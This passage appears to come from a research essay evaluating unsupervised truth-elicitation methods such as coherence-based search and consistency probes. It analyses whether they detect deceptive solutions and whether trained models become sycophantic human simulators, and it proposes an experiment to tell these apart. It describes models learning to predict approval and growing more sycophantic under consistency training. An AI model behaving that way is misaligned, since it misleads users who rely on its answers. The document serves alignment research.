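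The researchers first scored each set by adding up the log-probabilities that the judge gave to the solutions one at a time. The deceptive solutions scored higher on this measure. The researchers then subtracted this sum from the coherence of the whole set to get the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more predictable the solutions become when the judge sees them together. The honest solutions had higher PMI, so comparing the solutions provided information that the judge's separate scores did not.

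PMI differs from coherence, however. The next table gives invented scores, in bits, for two sets that fit the pattern Qiu and colleagues found.

| Solutions | Sum of separate scores | PMI | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | −220 | 30 | −190 |
| Deceptive | −200 | 15 | −185 |

PMI is higher for the honest set, but coherence is still higher for the deceptive one because it includes the separate scores. A search that maximises coherence could therefore choose the deceptive solutions. Qiu and colleagues report PMI for this test, so the reported result doesn't show which set such a search would choose.

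The separate scores measured how probable the text of a solution was. That is different from asking the judge whether the solution is correct, so the test doesn't show that using coherence is better than asking directly.

The test may also not cover every kind of falsehood. Honest solutions to related problems probably share correct methods, while made-up errors have little reason to match. A popular misconception could still be consistent, since the same mistake would appear in every answer. Qiu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method would detect deception that arose naturally or through adversarial training.

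They also compared priors, using eight models' answers to open-ended research questions. They calculated how coherent each model's answers were under Qwen3 priors of various sizes, then checked whether the models with more coherent answers had higher ratings on LMArena, the voting website formerly called Chatbot Arena. Small priors of every type gave similar results. As the priors grew, the trend was most favourable for base models, less favourable for reasoning models, and least favourable for chat models trained on human preferences.

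Qiu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that preference training pulls coherence away from accuracy. But the ratings measure which answers people prefer, so the test found only that coherence under a base model tracks human preferences better than coherence under a chat model does. That could be encouraging for truthfulness if visitors mostly vote for correct answers, but it could also mean that base models predict popular answers well. With only eight models, a correlation must also exceed about 0.7 for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

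### A coherent but false worldview

Qiu and colleagues go further and claim that making answers jointly plausible across many related contexts "is equivalent to actually being truthful". They argue that a liar has to avoid true statements that would expose the lie, so the whole set of answers will be improbable even though each one may look plausible.

This is a good argument about a liar who makes things up, but a worldview shared by many people is harder. Suppose that 70% of the writers who discuss MSG are careful but fallible. They give the true answer to any yes-or-no question about it 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The other 30% are campaigners who have all learned the same false account and give the false answer 95% of the time. If a prior has learned these proportions exactly, it gives these probabilities to the two extreme sets of answers:

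| Number of questions | Every answer true | Every answer false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.575 | 0.425 |
| 5 | 0.229 | 0.232 |
| 10 | 0.075 | 0.180 |
| 20 | 0.008 | 0.108 |

The true answer to each question is more probable than the false one, so a model that answered ten questions separately by choosing the likelier answer would get all ten right. But the most coherent set of ten answers is all false. Mutual predictability is also higher for the false set, at about −0.7 bits compared with −3.2 for the true set. Adding more questions of this kind makes the problem worse, because the campaigners agree with one another more than the careful writers do.

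Different questions could reverse the result. Suppose two more questions ask about basic chemistry, such as whether the glutamate in tomatoes is the same substance as the glutamate in MSG. Careful writers answer these correctly 95% of the time, but the campaigners are evenly split because the facts don't fit their account. The true set of 12 answers then has a joint probability of 0.068, which is higher than the 0.045 for the most plausible set that keeps the campaigners' ten answers.

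So the number of contexts matters less than how they connect to facts that the prior captures well and the false account explains badly. Qiu and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They warn that a search over many questions in a narrow field can outweigh the prior's information about that field, which could damage accuracy without limit. They also expect stronger reasoning models to find contradictions that the pretraining text doesn't make obvious, which would help if the false account does contain contradictions.

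One of their historical examples shows why finding a contradiction may not be enough to determine which belief to give up. They suggest that people recognised slavery as immoral because it conflicted with principles of innate human rights. But someone could also remove the conflict by denying that enslaved people had those rights, as many defenders of slavery did.

The prior has to settle such cases, and a developer can choose a different prior. Qiu and colleagues say that even a model of human preferences could serve as the prior. The same search would then be for the most coherent set of preferred answers.

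### What the search finds when truth has competition

Farquhar and colleagues object that many features other than truth are logically consistent. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this objection and propose mutual predictability as the solution. Canavan and colleagues tested cases in which another feature competes with truth. They included bootstrapped prompting, which is closely related to ICM, but not ICM itself.

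When a professor in the prompt endorsed a randomly chosen solution to a maths problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually reduced accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the methods follow whichever feature is most prominent in the model. If so, a respected person's opinion is more likely than a formatting detail to lead them away from the truth.

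Asking explicitly about the truth didn't reliably help. When the prompt asked whether political statements were accurate, all methods except those that combined many PCA probes followed the statements' political leaning more closely.

The pattern was similar for comments from a news site. Even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, most methods' answers matched the toxicity labels about as well as the sexual explicitness labels, or better. Bootstrapped prompting was the exception here, though it had failed on the political statements.

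In the test that mixed maths with political opinions, Canavan and colleagues measured relative confidence as the share of the variation in scores that came from the maths solutions. This share is 50% if a method treats the two groups identically, and approaches 100% if the method scores every opinion near the middle of the range. None of the unsupervised methods reached 60%. Bootstrapped prompting, for example, separated correct from incorrect maths well but was overconfident about the opinions.

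These results make the third premise doubtful for the methods tested, but they don't refute it for all methods. The salient-feature tests used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had to answer without reasoning first. Canavan and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning or more elaborate consistency rules, and they describe some of their datasets as unrealistic. They did try cluster normalization, which other researchers had designed to remove distracting features, but it didn't appreciably improve results when the professor's opinion was present.

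### What fine-tuning would learn from the labels

A model trained on very accurate labels may still learn to predict preferred answers. Suppose the search labels 1,000 questions, and the true answer is also the preferred one for 970 of them, all of which it labels correctly. On the other 30, it chooses the preferred answer 20 times and the true one 10 times. The labels are then 98% accurate, but a human simulator would match 990 of them and a direct reporter only 980, so training would slightly favour the simulator.

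Overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence of what a model has learned. If the search had chosen the true answer for 20 of the 30 questions, accuracy would have been 99%, and training would have favoured the direct reporter. The difference between 98% and 99% is easy to miss in an ordinary benchmark, but it changes which reporter fits better.

A developer might do better by training on easy questions with known answers and hoping the model applies the same idea of truth to hard ones. Canavan and colleagues tried this with a probe trained only on comparisons of numbers, such as whether one is larger than another, and then used it to separate malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one. Every other method they tested scored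 below 0.75 when at least 99% of its training examples were safe.

The larger model's result is encouraging, because number comparisons have little in common with malicious code. But people also approve of correct answers to number comparisons, so we can't tell from the labels whether the probe has learned truth or approval. Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect their simple methods to elicit superhuman knowledge from very powerful models. They give the example of human beliefs that are prominent and consistent but wrong.

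Training a model directly on a consistency function has the same problem. It can make a sycophantic model even more likely to agree with users, as it did with some models.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better experiment would use questions that raters reliably get wrong. For example, suppose a disease affects 1% of people, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 9% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has about a 9% chance of having the disease, because out of 1,000 people the test correctly identifies 9 and wrongly flags about 89. Many people would put the chance near 90%. The web contains many explanations of this puzzle, so the experimenters would need to write new versions of less famous ones.

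Researchers would first give raters the questions, with four possible answers each, and keep those where at least 80% of raters chose the same wrong answer. They would add an equal number of questions that raters usually get right. They would also check that the base model can answer the questions raters get wrong when its prompt includes correctly answered examples. Otherwise, a wrong answer after training might only show that the model didn't know the right one.

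The experimenters would then train separate copies of the same base model on a consistency function, on labels from ICM or bootstrapping, on a reward model fitted to the raters' choices, and on correct answers. They would train another copy on its own unfiltered answers to measure the effect of extra training alone. Repeating the experiment with a chat-tuned prior would show whether earlier preference training makes the raters' mistakes more common.

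Imitation is easier to distinguish from ordinary error when each question has four possible answers. Suppose a trained model gets 120 of 200 difficult questions wrong. If its mistakes had nothing to do with the raters, about 40 of them would match the raters' favourite wrong answer by chance. If 110 matched, the model would almost certainly have learned something about what people believe.

The experimenters would also keep some relations between questions out of training. For example, they might train the model to be consistent across paraphrases, negations and users' opinions, then test whether its percentages agree with its counts. Someone who puts the chance of disease at 90% may still correctly work out that there are 9 true positives and 89 false positives. A crude simulator would repeat this contradiction because its training did not penalise it, whereas a direct reporter would give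 percentages and counts that agree.

| What the model has learned | Difficult questions | Relations kept out of training | Different judge or author in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| To report what it knows | Mostly correct | Answers agree | Little change |
| To predict approval | Errors match the raters' | People's contradictions reappear | Answers follow the judge's beliefs |
| To keep up a character | Errors match the character's | Answers agree if the character's beliefs do | Answers follow the author's beliefs |

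No single column is enough to rule out imitation. A sophisticated simulator could pass the tests on new relations by predicting a more careful person's beliefs, and a character with accurate beliefs could do well on the difficult questions. The last column helps detect both, because the simulator's and the character's answers should change when the judge or author changes, even though the facts stay the same. The prompt would have to ask for the truth each time, since a model told to play a role should follow that instruction.

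A model could still pass by predicting what the experimenters believe, because they know the correct answers. To rule this out, the experimenters could record the model's answers to questions that nobody can yet settle, such as the results of clinical trials still in progress, and compare them with experts' predictions. Once the results were known, the most informative questions would be those to which most experts had given the same wrong answer. If the model did better than chance on these, it could not have done so by predicting the experts' answers.
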